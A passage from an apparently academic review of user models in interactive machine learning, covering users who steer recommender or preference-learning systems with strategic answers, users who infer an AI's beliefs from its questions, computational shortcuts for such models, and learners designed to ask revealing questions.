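For a user who plans only one step ahead, most of that work disappears. Let x̄_yes be the average of the features of all the words that might come up after a "yes", weighted by their probabilities, and let x̄_no be the same for a "no". Neither average depends on θ, because the literal bandit responds to the answer it gets and not to what the user really wants. The learner computes both averages once per question, and the Boltzmann formula then reduces to

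P(yes | h, θ) = σ(β·θ·(x̄_yes − x̄_no))

This is the literal user's logistic curve with different features. The features of the word on the screen drop out because the learner has already shown that word, so its score adds the same amount to the value of either answer. The user's yes-or-no answer about that word now depends on a comparison between two averages of other words, neither of which the user has seen.

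An answer meant to steer the AI can be much more informative than a literal one. Peltola and colleagues give the example of two items that share no features. A learner that takes answers literally learns nothing about item 2 from a "yes" about item 1, so it has to ask about both many times. If their relevances are 0.6 and 0.4, it needs about 30 questions on each to identify the better one 95% of the time. A planning user with a very high β says "yes" to item 1 only if it is the better item, because a "yes" makes the learner show it again, so a learner that models this planning needs only one answer.

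### One answer under two user models

Suppose that the item on the screen has a relevance of 0.4. If the user says yes, the next item will have a relevance of 0.8, and if the user says no, it will have one of 0.3. For simplicity, let the relevances serve as the rewards. A literal user says yes with probability 0.40. A user who plans one step ahead, with β = 5, says yes with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−5·(0.8 − 0.3))) = 0.92

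A literal user's "yes" is evidence that the item on the screen is relevant. When the planning user says "yes", it is evidence that the item shown after a "yes" is better than the one shown after a "no", and it carries no information about the item on the screen.

Suppose the learner considers two possibilities equally likely. Under A, the numbers are those just given. Under B, the item on the screen has a relevance of 0.6, "yes" leads to the item worth 0.3 and "no" to the one worth 0.8. If the user says yes, a learner with the passive user model lowers the probability of A from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 40%, while a learner with the active user model raises it to 92%.

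The next table shows the average probability that the learner, starting from 50%, assigns to the truth after one answer. The learner in the last row expects half of all answers to be literal and half to be planned.

| User model | Literal user | Planning user |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 52% | 42% |
| Active | 42% | 86% |
| Half and half | 47% | 64% |

When the active model is right, it helps the learner far more than the passive model does. When it is wrong, the learner ends up worse off than before it asked, because a literal user says no 60% of the time when A is true, and that answer makes the learner 92% certain of B.

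The passive model does badly with a planning user too, but that user still gets what they wanted, since a "yes" brings up the item worth 0.8. A user who plans one step ahead cares about the next item, not what the learner believes. The example also makes the difference between the two user models as large as possible. If the relevant items also lead to better items, a "yes" means much the same under both models.

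### Simulated users

Peltola and colleagues ran their simulations on sets of 100 words, drawn at random from 10,000, with features from a standard language-processing dataset. In each of 100 replications, one word was the target and the learner asked 30 questions. The simulated users were either passive, answering literally, or active, planning one step ahead with β = 20. The learner modelled the user as either passive or active. They scored the learner on the total relevance of the words it asked about and on the probability that it ranked the more relevant of two random words first.

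A passive user paired with a passive user model was the ordinary bandit. An active user did markedly better than this, even when the learner took the answers at face value. Performance improved markedly again when the learner also had the active user model, and the learner ranked the words better by the end. Performance fell markedly when a passive user was paired with the active user model.

It is not obvious why false answers should help a literal learner. According to NeurIPS's review summary for *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (2019), the reviewers' only significant reservation was that they would have liked a better intuitive explanation of why "fake labels" help and under what conditions.

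The simulation's settings may explain why steering helps. The target word had a relevance of 98%, a word halfway similar to it 50%, and a word with no similarity 2%. Most words in a random set are much less than halfway similar to the target, so a literal user begins by answering "no" many times, and each "no" is consistent with almost any target. A planning user can answer "yes" to a weakly related word to guide the system towards the target. In a second setting, an unrelated word had a relevance of 12% and a halfway similar one 73%, which makes literal answers more informative. Steering a literal learner brought smaller gains in this setting, as this explanation would predict. An active user paired with the active user model still did considerably better than the ordinary bandit.

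The simulated planner responds to differences that no person could foresee. With β = 20 and the scale of the scores in the main setting, it picks the better answer 96% of the time even when the next word's similarity to the target (1 is a perfect match) differs by only 0.02 between the two answers. With β = 5 in the second setting, the figure is 65%, and Peltola and colleagues found that performance dropped markedly. The size of the gain in the main simulations is therefore a poor guide to what real users would achieve.

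Total relevance was also higher when the user planned two, three or four steps ahead instead of one and the learner's user model matched this, especially at three and four steps. The main results held on two other datasets, of wines and plant leaves, and with 500 words. *Theory of mind based models in human-AI interaction* (Çelikok, 2018), a master's thesis from the same group, also reports higher payoffs and better rankings when users plan several steps ahead and the system takes this into account.

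Steering can also help learners that aren't bandits. In another experiment, the learner was a classifier that told better wines from worse ones and always asked for the label it was least certain about. The simulated user knew the true labels of all 2,000 wines the classifier might ask about, and gave a false one whenever that would make the classifier more accurate after the next update. After about 20 labels, the classifier was nearly as accurate as one trained on all 2,000 true labels.

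### Allowing for both kinds of user

A designer rarely knows in advance whether people will steer, and the wrong guess is costly in either direction. Peltola and colleagues therefore combine the two user models in a mixture:

P(y | h, θ, α) = (1 − α)·P_literal(y | x, θ) + α·P_planning(y | h, θ)

α is the share of answers that the user plans. The learner starts by giving every value of α from 0 to 1 equal probability, then estimates α and θ together from the answers. The formula applies to each answer separately, so the same person can answer literally at one moment and steer at the next.

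In the simulations, the mixture did about as well as the correct model with both kinds of user. A learner that kept α at one half lost much of the benefit, as the last row of the table above shows. Adjusting α soon removes this loss, because the learner puts less weight on the model that doesn't fit the user. If A were already known to be true, a single "yes" would multiply the odds that the user is planning rather than answering literally by 2.3, since planning users give that answer 92% of the time and literal users 40%. In practice the learner has to learn θ at the same time, and it can learn about α only from questions on which the two models disagree.

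The mixture accounts for only two kinds of user. Someone who plans four steps ahead, or who misunderstands how the bandit works, matches neither. How much harm such modelling errors do in general is a separate question.

### A study with people

Peltola and colleagues also tested the mixture with ten university students and researchers. Each participant got a target word and had to help the system find it as fast as possible by answering yes or no to up to 15 questions of the form "Is this word relevant?" Each of the 20 words was the target once with the passive user model and once with the mixture, whose planning component looked one step ahead. The order was random, both systems started from the same question, and participants did not know which one they were using. They received a cinema ticket, and a second one if the system found the word quickly enough.

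Participants collected more relevance with the mixture than with the passive model. The difference was significant at the 1% level after 12 questions.

The cause of the gain is less clear. The study, which Peltola and colleagues call a proof of concept, varied only the learner's user model and did not measure whether anyone planned. People could give answers that look planned without having any beliefs about the learner. Suppose the target is "violin" and the system, after several words about cars, asks about "guitar". Someone may say yes just because "guitar" is much closer to the target than the earlier words were. The planning model would interpret that answer correctly, because "yes" does lead to better words, even though the person was only comparing words. The instructions also told people to help the system, and a prize rewarded them for doing so. Visitors to a shop have no such instructions,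 so other kinds of evidence are needed to establish whether they steer.

The paper also draws the design lesson that users can steer a system well only if they can predict how it will respond. An opaque system is therefore harder to steer, and its users' answers are harder to model.

### When the user is wrong about the AI

The planning user in these simulations always knows exactly what a literal bandit would believe. Katt and Kaski (2026), in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, drop part of that assumption. They define a user by three things: what the user wants, the prior that the user thinks the AI started with, and an objective. The objective, U, assigns a value to each set of beliefs the AI might end up with. In the notation used so far, with p_AI for the AI's beliefs as the user imagines them, the user's answer follows

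P(y | x, h, θ) ∝ exp(U(p_AI after h, x and y, θ))

Like the teaching user at level 3, a user who steers the AI can care directly about whether the AI has understood, whereas the bandit user cares about the next item.

Steering can make the AI's estimate worse if the user is wrong about its prior. Suppose the car site starts with an estimate of what a visitor wants to spend and, after one click, moves it halfway towards the price of the chosen car. A visitor who wants to spend €25,000 believes the estimate starts at €15,000. Clicking on a €25,000 car would then raise it only to €20,000, so the visitor clicks on a €35,000 car to bring it to €25,000. But if the estimate actually started at €25,000, this click raises it to €30,000, whereas clicking on a €25,000 car would have left it correct.

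A learner could undo the steering by calculating backwards. If it knows that the visitor imagines a starting point of €15,000 and aims for the right final estimate, it can infer from the €35,000 click that the visitor wants to spend (15,000 + 35,000) / 2 = €25,000. This works whatever the site's real starting point was, as long as the learner knows the one the visitor imagines. Katt and Kaski acknowledge that their learner relies on knowing both the imagined prior and the objective. In practice, a learner would have to estimate them, and a visitor's idea of the site may also change with every pair of cars it shows.

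Another consequence is that the answers are no longer independent of each other. For a literal user, a learner can multiply the probabilities of all the answers in any order and arrive at the same beliefs. For a user who steers, each answer depends on the questions and answers before it, so the learner has to go through them in sequence:

P(θ | all answers) ∝ P(θ) · Π P(yᵢ | xᵢ, everything before question i, θ)

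A "yes" to the same question can mean one thing at the start and another after ten answers, when the user thinks the AI has almost learned what they want. A company can't interpret its customers' ratings this way unless it stores their order and what the system had shown each customer before each rating.

Katt and Kaski tested the effect of users who steer the AI in two simulations, both with standard AI systems that take feedback at face value. One was in Bayesian optimisation, where an AI searches for the highest point of an unknown function using only a few measurements. The simulated user scored each point the AI asked about, choosing scores to move the AI's best guess towards the true maximum. The AI did much better than with the true scores when the user was right about its prior, but did poorly when the user was wrong about it.

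In the other simulation, users chose which items to label, and the AI had to learn their preferences from those labels. Some ways of choosing worked about as well as labelling items at random, which is what such systems usually assume, but others did not. When users labelled their favourite items and those that only just missed being good enough, the AI's picture of their preferences was significantly less accurate, though Katt and Kaski consider this way of choosing quite reasonable. They call the work preliminary and tested no real people. Still, the optimisation result suggests that the gains Peltola and colleagues found with literal learners depend on users being right about the AI, as their simulated users always were.

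### What it costs to compute

A learner that models a planning user has to simulate how that user predicts the learner's own behaviour, and it has to finish before the next question appears. The amount of computation depends mostly on how far ahead the user plans. If there are K items to ask about and the user plans T steps ahead, there are K^T sequences of items for each answer the user might give now. With 100 words and four steps, that is 100 million sequences each for "yes" and "no".

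Peltola and colleagues avoid this with "virtual arms". At each future step, the simulation replaces all the possible words with one imaginary word whose features are their weighted average. Only the user's yes-or-no answers then branch, which leaves 2^(T−1) sequences, or eight for four steps. The method is exact if the bandit picks its next word without any randomness. It is also exact for a user who plans one step ahead, because the average score of several words equals the score of their average. In other cases it is an approximation. For example, if the next car is equally likely to be a city runabout or a limousine, the virtual car is a mid-priced saloon, and the bandit would react to an answer about it differently than to an answer about either real car. A real user could also see which car comes up before responding, but the simulated user has to commit to one response for both, so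 the method tends to undervalue answers that keep options open.

Calculating the averages also adds to the computation. A bandit needs only one random draw from its beliefs to ask a question, but the user model needs the probability of every word that could come next. No formula gives these probabilities, so the learner estimates them from many random draws, which introduces some sampling error.

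The learner's beliefs about θ also have no exact formula. Peltola and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable θ and fits a bell curve around it, whose width is set by the curvature at that point. This works about as well for a user who plans one step ahead as for a literal one, because the two user models have the same mathematical form and a single peak. The mixture is harder to approximate. A surprising "yes" may mean that the item is relevant or that the user is steering, and these explanations can produce two separate peaks. The Laplace approximation keeps only the peak it finds, so the learner seems more certain than it should be.

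Even with shortcuts of this kind, planning with a user model can be too slow for a conversation. In *Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents* (Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues, 2024), an AI and a simulated user searched together for the maximum of a function, with the AI choosing one coordinate of each point and the user the other. The AI used the Laplace approximation to estimate how cautiously the user updated their beliefs and how much they liked to explore, then simulated the user's future choices to plan its own. Planning this way helped the team as long as the user did not explore too much, but each action took about a minute to compute.

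Another approach is to track a limited number of guesses about the user. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated users who forget part of what they have seen in a maze and then act sensibly on false beliefs. Their method, nested particle filtering, keeps a set of guesses about how forgetful the user is and, for each one, a set of guesses about what the user currently remembers. Guesses that predict the user's next action well gain weight. The number of operations in an exact calculation grows like |S|^t · t!, where |S| is the number of possible states and t the number of steps so far. With ten states and ten steps, an exact calculation takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, while the method takes 100,000 if it uses ten guesses about forgetfulness and a hundred guesses about memory for each. The method recovered the users' forgetfulness in under 100 steps. But it only works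 for degrees of forgetfulness for which someone has already worked out the user's behaviour, and the beliefs it tracked were about the maze, not the AI.

Better software can also save time. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces memo, a language for programs in which simulated minds reason about other minds. It turns such models into operations on large arrays, which graphics processors can carry out in parallel. According to MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*, some models run 3,000 times faster as a result. memo also catches an easy mistake in nested models, which is to give one simulated mind access to what only another should know. In the bandit model, for example, the imagined bandit must not have access to θ, which the user knows. But with 100 words, each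 further step of exact planning still multiplies the work by 100, so a program that runs 3,000 times faster can plan less than two steps further ahead in the same time.

Doing the computation in advance saves the most time. *Differentiable User Models* (Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski, 2022) trains a neural network on simulated users to predict a new user's actions from a few earlier ones. Its example is a detailed model of how people's eyes move when they search a menu. Fitting that model to one person had taken 700 hours of processor time with earlier methods, whereas the network needed about 8 milliseconds per action on a laptop. An assistant that used the network to suggest submenus cut simulated users' search time by 45.7%, compared with 46.0% if it had known exactly what they were looking for. The paper names the planning user of Peltola and colleagues as a prime candidate for the same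 method.

Such a network, called a surrogate, describes each user by internal numbers that have no fixed meaning. A designer can use it to predict what the user will do next but cannot read off θ, which preference learning aims to find. The surrogate may also violate constraints that the original model always satisfies, and it inherits the simulator's errors. When about 35% of the simulated eye movements went to random places, the network's accuracy after one observed search fell from 95% to 85% on users who did not behave like that. Random errors are fairly mild, and Hämäläinen and colleagues leave systematic ones to future work. A surrogate trained on planning users and then used on literal ones would make a systematic error.

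Changing the user model usually means retraining the network, which is inconvenient for a designer who wants to compare users with different horizons. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) presents CogFormerV2, a system that trains one network on a family of decision-making models so that researchers can change an assumption without retraining.

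## Modelling a user who reads the AI's beliefs from its questions

The planning user in the bandit model always knows what the AI believes. Real users can't see the AI's beliefs, but they can see its questions. The level 3 user of Keurulainen and colleagues infers from those questions the belief that would have led the AI to ask them, then chooses answers with that belief in mind.

### From question to belief

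The expected information gain of a question depends on what the learner already believes, so the learner's choice of question is evidence about that belief. As before, p_AI stands for the AI's beliefs as the user imagines them, and b gives a probability to each candidate p_AI. After seeing question x, the user applies Bayes' rule:

b(p_AI | x) = P(x | p_AI) · b(p_AI) / P(x)

P(x | p_AI) is the user's assumption about how the learner chooses questions. Keurulainen and colleagues use the Boltzmann formula again, with information gain as the value of a question:

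P(x | p_AI) = exp(β·EIG(x, p_AI)) / Σ exp(β·EIG(x′, p_AI))

The sum runs over every question the learner could have asked, so the questions it passed over also affect what the user infers.

Suppose a buyer wants a car for €5,000, €10,000 or €50,000, and the site can ask one of two questions. Question A is "used or luxury?", which every buyer answers correctly. Question B is "€5,000 or €10,000?", which a luxury buyer answers at random. The buyer thinks the site either believes they want a used car or is undecided.

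| | Site thinks "used-car buyer" | Site is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in €5,000, €10,000 and €50,000 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 |
| Information gain from A | 0.47 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Information gain from B | 0.90 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Probability of asking A (β = 2) | 30% | 73% |
| Probability of asking B (β = 2) | 70% | 27% |

Under either belief, the site can't predict the answer to B at all, so the question would be worth 1 bit if luxury buyers didn't answer at random. Their random answers reduce this by 0.10 bits in the first case and 0.5 bits in the second.

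A buyer who starts from even odds and sees B puts the probability of "used-car buyer" at 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.27) = 0.72. If the site asks two such questions on the same page, the probability rises to 0.87. A single question A would lower it from 0.5 to 0.29.

### Choosing an answer

A user who has guessed the learner's belief can try to correct it. Keurulainen and colleagues call this strategic teaching and define it by

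P(y | x, θ, b) ∝ exp(β · average over b of p_AI(θ | x, y))

Here p_AI(θ | x, y) is the probability that a literal learner with belief p_AI would assign to the user's true θ after the answer y. The user averages over b because they are uncertain about the learner's belief. β measures how reliably the user picks the more helpful answer.

By Bayes' rule, an answer raises the learner's belief in θ only if a literal user with that θ would give the answer more often than the learner expects. The best answer therefore depends on what the learner expects. In the earlier example, a visitor wants to spend €25,000 and has to choose between cars at €20,000 and €35,000. If a car loses one unit of value for every €10,000 between its price and the one the visitor wants, and β = 1 for literal answers, a literal visitor who wants to spend €25,000 picks the more expensive car 38% of the time.

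If the site assigns a probability of 10% to €25,000 and the other 90% to prices up to €20,000, clicking on the more expensive car raises the probability of €25,000 to 19%, while clicking on the cheaper one lowers it to 8%. This is because people who want cars at the lower prices pick the more expensive one 18% of the time, which makes the overall probability of that click about 20%. If the site instead assigns the 90% to prices of €35,000 and above, the cheaper car is the better choice, because clicking on it raises the probability of €25,000 to 27%, while clicking on the more expensive one lowers it to 5%.

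A visitor who can't tell which of these beliefs the site holds has to weigh how likely each one is. The more expensive car is the better answer only if the visitor is more than about 67% sure that the site believes they are a bargain hunter. Being asked to compare a few pairs of old hatchbacks could make the visitor that sure.

Sometimes no answer to the AI's question can correct its belief about the user. In the three-price example, a buyer who wants the €50,000 car may realise from question B that the site takes them for a used-car buyer. But luxury buyers answer B at random, so either answer leaves the site's probability for €50,000 at 10%. To correct the site, this buyer needs some way to volunteer information.

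### The belief that best explains the questions

On a real site, prices vary continuously. Each possible belief is then a curve, and b is a distribution over curves, which is hard to compute with. In their simulations, Keurulainen and colleagues have the user settle on a single best guess by maximum likelihood, which means picking the belief under which the observed questions are most probable. They reduce this to

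best guess = the p_AI that maximises Σ EIG(xᵢ, p_AI)

where the sum runs over the questions the user has seen. In other words, the user attributes to the learner the belief that makes its questions most informative.

This version leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which can change the result because the denominator differs from one belief to another. Suppose the site asks A and B together. Their gains add up to 1.37 bits for a site that thinks "used-car buyer" and 1.5 bits for an undecided one, so the simplified rule picks "undecided". With the denominator included, "used-car buyer" is slightly more probable, by 51% to 49%. The simplified rule tends to attribute too much uncertainty to the learner because an uncertain learner has more to gain from most questions.

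### The simulated car buyer

Keurulainen and colleagues tested this user in a simulation of the car site. On the paper's normalised price scale, the site's prior has two peaks, at −3 for used-car buyers and 3 for luxury buyers.

In the first simulation, the site assigned a 90% probability to the visitor belonging to the used-car group, and prices within each group had a standard deviation of 1. Its belief was therefore mostly concentrated around one peak. The user saw five questions, each a pair of prices, and looked for the belief that best explained them. The recovered belief gave similar predictions to the true belief about which other pairs would be informative to the site.

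The second simulation reduced the site's confidence in the used-car group to 60% and halved the standard deviations. The site now had to find out both the visitor's group and the price within it. This problem is harder, so the user was given 20 questions. The user located the two peaks and recognised that the site was unsure about the group, but Keurulainen and colleagues report that the user can't always recover the exact belief.

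The third simulation tested whether these inferences change how the user teaches. The visitor's true price was 2, which belongs to the luxury group, while the site again favoured the used-car group. The user could now choose a complete teaching example, made up of two prices and a statement of which is better. A user who ignored the site's questions and assumed that the site considered all prices equally likely chose two prices close to 2. A user who had detected the site's false belief from five questions chose one price near the peak of that belief and one near the true price.

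A rough calculation shows why the contrast works better. If each group is a single point, at −3 or 3, and value falls by one for each unit of distance, a user who says that 2 is better than −3 raises the site's probability for the luxury group from 10% to 94%. A user who says that 2 is better than 1.5 raises it only to 15%, because people who want used cars also give that answer fairly often.

These results all come from simulations with no human participants, and they are illustrative examples rather than success rates over many runs. The simulated user also had an advantage because the site chose its questions by exactly the rule the user assumed. Keurulainen and colleagues offer the model as a hypothesis for user studies to test.

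### Knowing how the AI chooses its questions

How much a user can learn about the learner's beliefs from a question depends on how consistently the learner picks informative ones. In the three-price example, a single question B moves the buyer's belief from even odds to 0.92 if β is 5, and doesn't change it if β is 0. If the buyer assumes that β is 2 but the site is choosing questions at random, one question will still move the buyer's belief to 0.72 or 0.29, even though the choice of question is no evidence of what the site believes.

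The learner may also choose items for reasons other than gaining information. A bandit algorithm shows items that it predicts the user will like, and a shop may show a limousine because the manufacturer paid for the space. A visitor who assumes that the site is trying to learn their preferences would mistake the limousine for a sign that it is unsure whether they want one.

People might also use a simpler rule. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, propose that people expect the options in a question to resemble what a robot has learned:

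P(x | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_x, σ_x) − z‖²)

Here z describes the behaviour the robot has learned and how unsure it is about each feature of that behaviour. μ_x and σ_x are the average and spread of the same features across the options in question x. If both options stack the dishes but one carries them higher, people conclude, without having to calculate information gain, that the robot knows about stacking and is unsure about height.

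Habibian and colleagues tested this in an online survey of 50 people, who watched videos of a robot arm asking questions and rated how well the robot understood three preferences. The participants correctly identified what the robot was unsure about. However, the robot had chosen its questions to make its uncertainty easy to infer, and someone reasoning about information gain would probably have reached the same conclusions.

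The two rules diverge when a learner is nearly certain. Suppose the site assigns a probability of 90% to €10,000, 8% to €50,000 and 2% to €5,000. It gains 0.40 bits from A and 0.25 from B, so it is more likely to ask "used or luxury?". A buyer who expects the options to resemble what the site has learned would conclude that the site has no idea which group they belong to. Habibian and colleagues describe a similar mistake with the dishes. A robot that knows where to stack them but not how high to carry them may show one low path that stacks them and one high path that doesn't. People then wrongly conclude that the robot is still unsure about stacking.

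Habibian and colleagues report that, in simulations and in-person studies, people learned no more about the robot's learning from questions chosen purely for information than from random questions. In the simulations, this partly reflects the set-up, since the simulated people interpreted questions by the resemblance rule. But if real people also interpret questions that way, Keurulainen and colleagues' level 3 user is a poor model of them in the case it was designed for.

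### Different beliefs, same questions

Even a user who knows the learner's rule may not be able to recover its belief. Suppose the site gives the three prices probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Swapping the first two leaves the information gains from A and B exactly the same. However many of these questions the site asks together, the buyer can't tell whether it favours €5,000 or €10,000, because information gain depends on how unsure the site is, not on which price it favours. The simulated user of Keurulainen and colleagues had more information, because the site chose the exact prices in each pair and these revealed where its peaks were.

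A learner can also hide what it knows on purpose. *Private Sequential Learning* (2018) studies a learner that searches for a number between 0 and 1 while an adversary sees its questions but not the answers. The learner can conceal the number by randomising its questions, even if the adversary knows its strategy. *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (2019) works out how many questions this takes. A user is better placed than this adversary to infer what the learner knows, because the user gave the answers.

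### Beliefs that change with every answer

The maximum-likelihood rule assumes that all the questions come from one fixed belief, but a site that learns changes its belief after each answer. Suppose the site asks B, the buyer answers "€10,000", and the site then asks A. If the buyer ignores the effect of that answer, the evidence from the two questions almost cancels out, and the probability that the site started with the belief "used-car buyer" falls from 0.72 back to 0.51.

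But after the answer, the site has ruled out €5,000, so it would learn little from repeating B, whatever it believed at first. It asks A 64% of the time if it started with "used-car buyer" and 80% of the time if it started undecided, so A is only weak evidence of its initial belief. A buyer who allows for this stays at 0.68, but has to simulate the site's update under each belief it might have started with, and the number of steps to simulate grows with every question.

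Habibian and colleagues avoid this by assuming that people consider only the last few questions and treat the robot's knowledge as constant across them. This assumption keeps the calculation short, but it is least accurate at the start, when a learner's belief usually changes fastest.

A user who misses some of the learning falls further behind. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, consider a household robot that several family members teach at different times. Each has a picture of what the robot knows, and that picture goes out of date whenever someone else teaches it. They call the gap teacher-model drift and measure it in bits:

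D = log₂(possibilities the teacher thinks are open / possibilities that are really open)

If only a quarter of the possibilities the teacher considers open are actually open, the drift D is 2 bits. Mirenzi and Admoni prove that, when answers contain no errors, an example the teacher expects to give the learner n bits of information gives it at least n − D bits. With a drift of 2 bits, an example expected to give 2 bits might teach the learner nothing.

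In their simulations, four teachers took turns choosing the examples. Teachers with an up-to-date picture of the learner needed about 0.8 rounds for each dimension of the problem to reach a set level of accuracy, and teachers whose picture had become outdated needed about 1.1. Both did better than a learner that chose its own questions without guidance, which needed about 1.6. Mirenzi and Admoni also ran a study in which 101 people shared the teaching with a simulated partner. The robot ended up closer to the true goal when it told people what would best correct their picture of it, though the effects were small.

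### What people infer in practice

People consider why someone is asking them a question. *Why do you ask?* (Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues) models a classic finding that people answer the same question more or less informatively depending on what they think the questioner's goal is. *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023) found in two studies that when people add information to a "yes" or "no", they choose what is relevant to the questioner's goals. Bonawitz et al. (2020) suggest that when children change their answer after a neutral follow-up question, they too may be inferring the questioner's intentions, rather than just being inconsistent.

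However, people do not all infer the same purpose. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025) reports an exploratory study in which 35 people read short scenes and named goals that might lie behind a question. Of their responses, 42% were about specific aspects of the situation and 35% were about getting the thing the question mentioned. These studies are also about a questioner's goals, which may be easier to guess than a probability distribution.

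The idea that a robot's questions reveal its uncertainty goes back at least to 2010, when *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, described active learning as inherently transparent for this reason. Their robot, Simon, learned to recognise arrangements of coloured paper shapes and asked about new ones by pointing, looking and lighting up its ears in the colour it wanted. In a pilot study with nine people, seven saw these gestures and five of the seven misunderstood them. One interpretation was that red ears meant anger. The two who understood taught Simon to an accuracy of 94% in 20 minutes. The five who didn't reached 71% in 32 minutes, worse than the 80% in 25 minutes reached by the two people whose robot asked nothing. The groups are far too small to draw conclusions from, but it is plausible that a misunderstood question does more harm than no question, because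 people may stop keeping track of what they have taught.

More recent work suggests that even clear questions don't fully show people what a robot is unsure about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reports a study in which 12 people compared pairs of movements by a simulated robot carrying a mug of coffee. The robot chose its questions for information gain. In half of the conditions, it also named the feature it was unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asked people to focus on it. With this explanation, the robot learned the true preferences better, and participants said they understood the purpose of the questions better. If people could easily infer the robot's uncertainty from its questions, the explanation should have helped their understanding less. The improvement in learning is harder to interpret, since the explanation also told people what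 to pay attention to.

Questions help people notice what a robot doesn't know. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people tidied a room while teaching a household robot about the objects in it. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the burden of working out what the robot still needed to know at 4.7 when they had to take the initiative, and at 2.7 to 2.9 when the robot asked questions. One participant realised only from a question that the robot needed to know what a laptop was for. Another couldn't tell whether the things the robot hadn't asked about were unnecessary or overlooked. In the Boltzmann formula, the questions a learner doesn't ask are also evidence of its beliefs, but users can interpret them only if they know which questions it could have asked.

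A user model can also allow for people who misinterpret what a learner communicates. Callaghan and colleagues model two biases. Under confirmation bias, teachers expect the learner's statements to be about the rule they are teaching. Under the representativeness heuristic, they overestimate how much the learner can infer from typical examples, so a teacher whose rule is "red in the first bin, blue in the second" keeps sorting red and blue cards and neglects the ones that would rule out other rules. The learner considers several versions of the teacher, with biases of different strengths, and gives more weight to those that predict which cards the teacher plays. In simulations, it ended up giving the correct version a probability of 0.99 when the teacher was biased and 0.9 when the teacher was not. The correct version is unknown for a real teacher, so their study with people measured how informative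 the teaching was instead. The 30 people whose data they analysed chose more informative cards when the learner's feedback took these possible biases into account.

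## Designing questions that correct the user's picture of the AI

People often misjudge what an AI has learned, and its questions can make this worse. A pragmatic learner, at level 4, models how the user will interpret a question and can take this into account before asking. This helps because users who know what the learner believes can give more useful answers. For example, the visitor who wants to spend €25,000 should click on the €35,000 car only if fairly sure that the site takes them for a bargain hunter, and a clear question can give them that confidence.

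### Getting information and giving it

Let p* be the learner's actual belief about what the user wants, and let b(p | x) be the probability that the user gives to the learner holding belief p after seeing question x. The level 4 objective of Keurulainen and colleagues is to choose the question x that maximises

U(x) = b(p* | x)

The learner asks the question that makes its actual belief easiest for the user to identify. To find that question, it has to simulate the user's Bayesian update for every question it could ask, so it must assume what the user thought beforehand and how the user interprets questions. Keurulainen and colleagues add that a learner could similarly use questions to tell the user which features matter.

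This objective ignores the answer, so a learner that used nothing else might never find out what the user wants. Keurulainen and colleagues propose a weighted combination with the level 2 objective. If that objective is expected information gain, the combination is

J(x) = EIG(x) + λ·b(p* | x)

The weight λ determines how much information the learner will give up to be better understood. At λ = 1, raising the probability the user assigns to the true belief by 10 percentage points is worth 0.1 bits of information.

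Take again the buyer who wants a car for €5,000, €10,000 or €50,000. The site assigns a probability of 90% to €10,000, 8% to €50,000 and 2% to €5,000. The buyer thinks the site is equally likely to hold this belief or to be undecided, with 50% on €50,000 and 25% on each of the other prices. The site can ask "used or luxury?" or "€5,000 or €10,000?", as before. It can also ask whether the buyer would rather spend €10,000 or €1 million, which every buyer answers the same way. The buyer assumes the site chooses its questions for information gain, with β = 2.

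| Question | Information gain for the site | Buyer's probability that the site has almost settled |
|---|---|---|
| "Used or luxury?" | 0.40 bits | 41% |
| "€5,000 or €10,000?" | 0.25 bits | 58% |
| "€10,000 or €1 million?" | 0 bits | 69% |

"Used or luxury?" gives the site the most information, but it makes the buyer's picture of the site less accurate, because an undecided site would be even more likely to ask it. The question about €1 million is useless to the site but reveals the most to the buyer. A site with a lot left to learn would rarely waste a turn on it, so the buyer concludes that the site has little left to learn.

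The best question therefore depends on λ. If λ is below about 0.9, the site should ask "used or luxury?". Between 0.9 and 2.1, it should ask "€5,000 or €10,000?", which does reasonably well on both criteria. Above 2.1, it should ask about €1 million.

A pragmatic learner can convey only what its user can infer from a question. Here, even the most revealing question raises the buyer's probability only from 50% to 69%. As in the earlier example with these prices, this buyer can't infer from any of the three questions whether the site favours €10,000 or €5,000.

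### A robot that asks revealing questions

Habibian and colleagues had already built a robot with an objective of this form in 2021. Their robot assumes people follow the resemblance rule, so a revealing question shows movements whose average matches the behaviour the robot has learned and that vary only in the features it is unsure about.

To show that it is unsure only about height, the dish-stacking robot might present two movements that both stack the dishes correctly, one going from low to high and the other from high to low. The person can see the robot is unsure about height, but both movements have the same average height, so the robot learns nothing from the answer. A robot that uses the combined objective might instead present one movement that stays low throughout and another that starts high and comes down to stack the dishes. This question still shows that the robot knows where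 the dishes go, and the robot now learns something about height from the answer.

The balance between the two aims shifts over time even if λ stays the same. Habibian and colleagues prove that, if the user's preferences are fixed and their answers are always consistent with them, the information left to gain shrinks towards zero. The robot therefore ends up asking purely revealing questions for any λ above zero.

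They simulated 100 users for each of two tasks. With λ = 1, the robot learned as fast as one that chose questions only for information gain, and users understood it about as well as one that asked only revealing questions. The robot that asked only revealing questions learned about as slowly as one that asked at random. Even at λ = 0.5, the combined objective kept users better informed than information gain alone. Since these simulated users followed the resemblance rule exactly, the studies with people are a more important test.

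Two such studies, each with ten participants, compared the combined objective with pure information gain. In the first, participants answered eight questions per task. They found the questions easier to answer, more revealing and better focused when the robot used the combined objective (p < 0.01 for each), and they rated the learned behaviour similarly under both objectives (p = 0.23).

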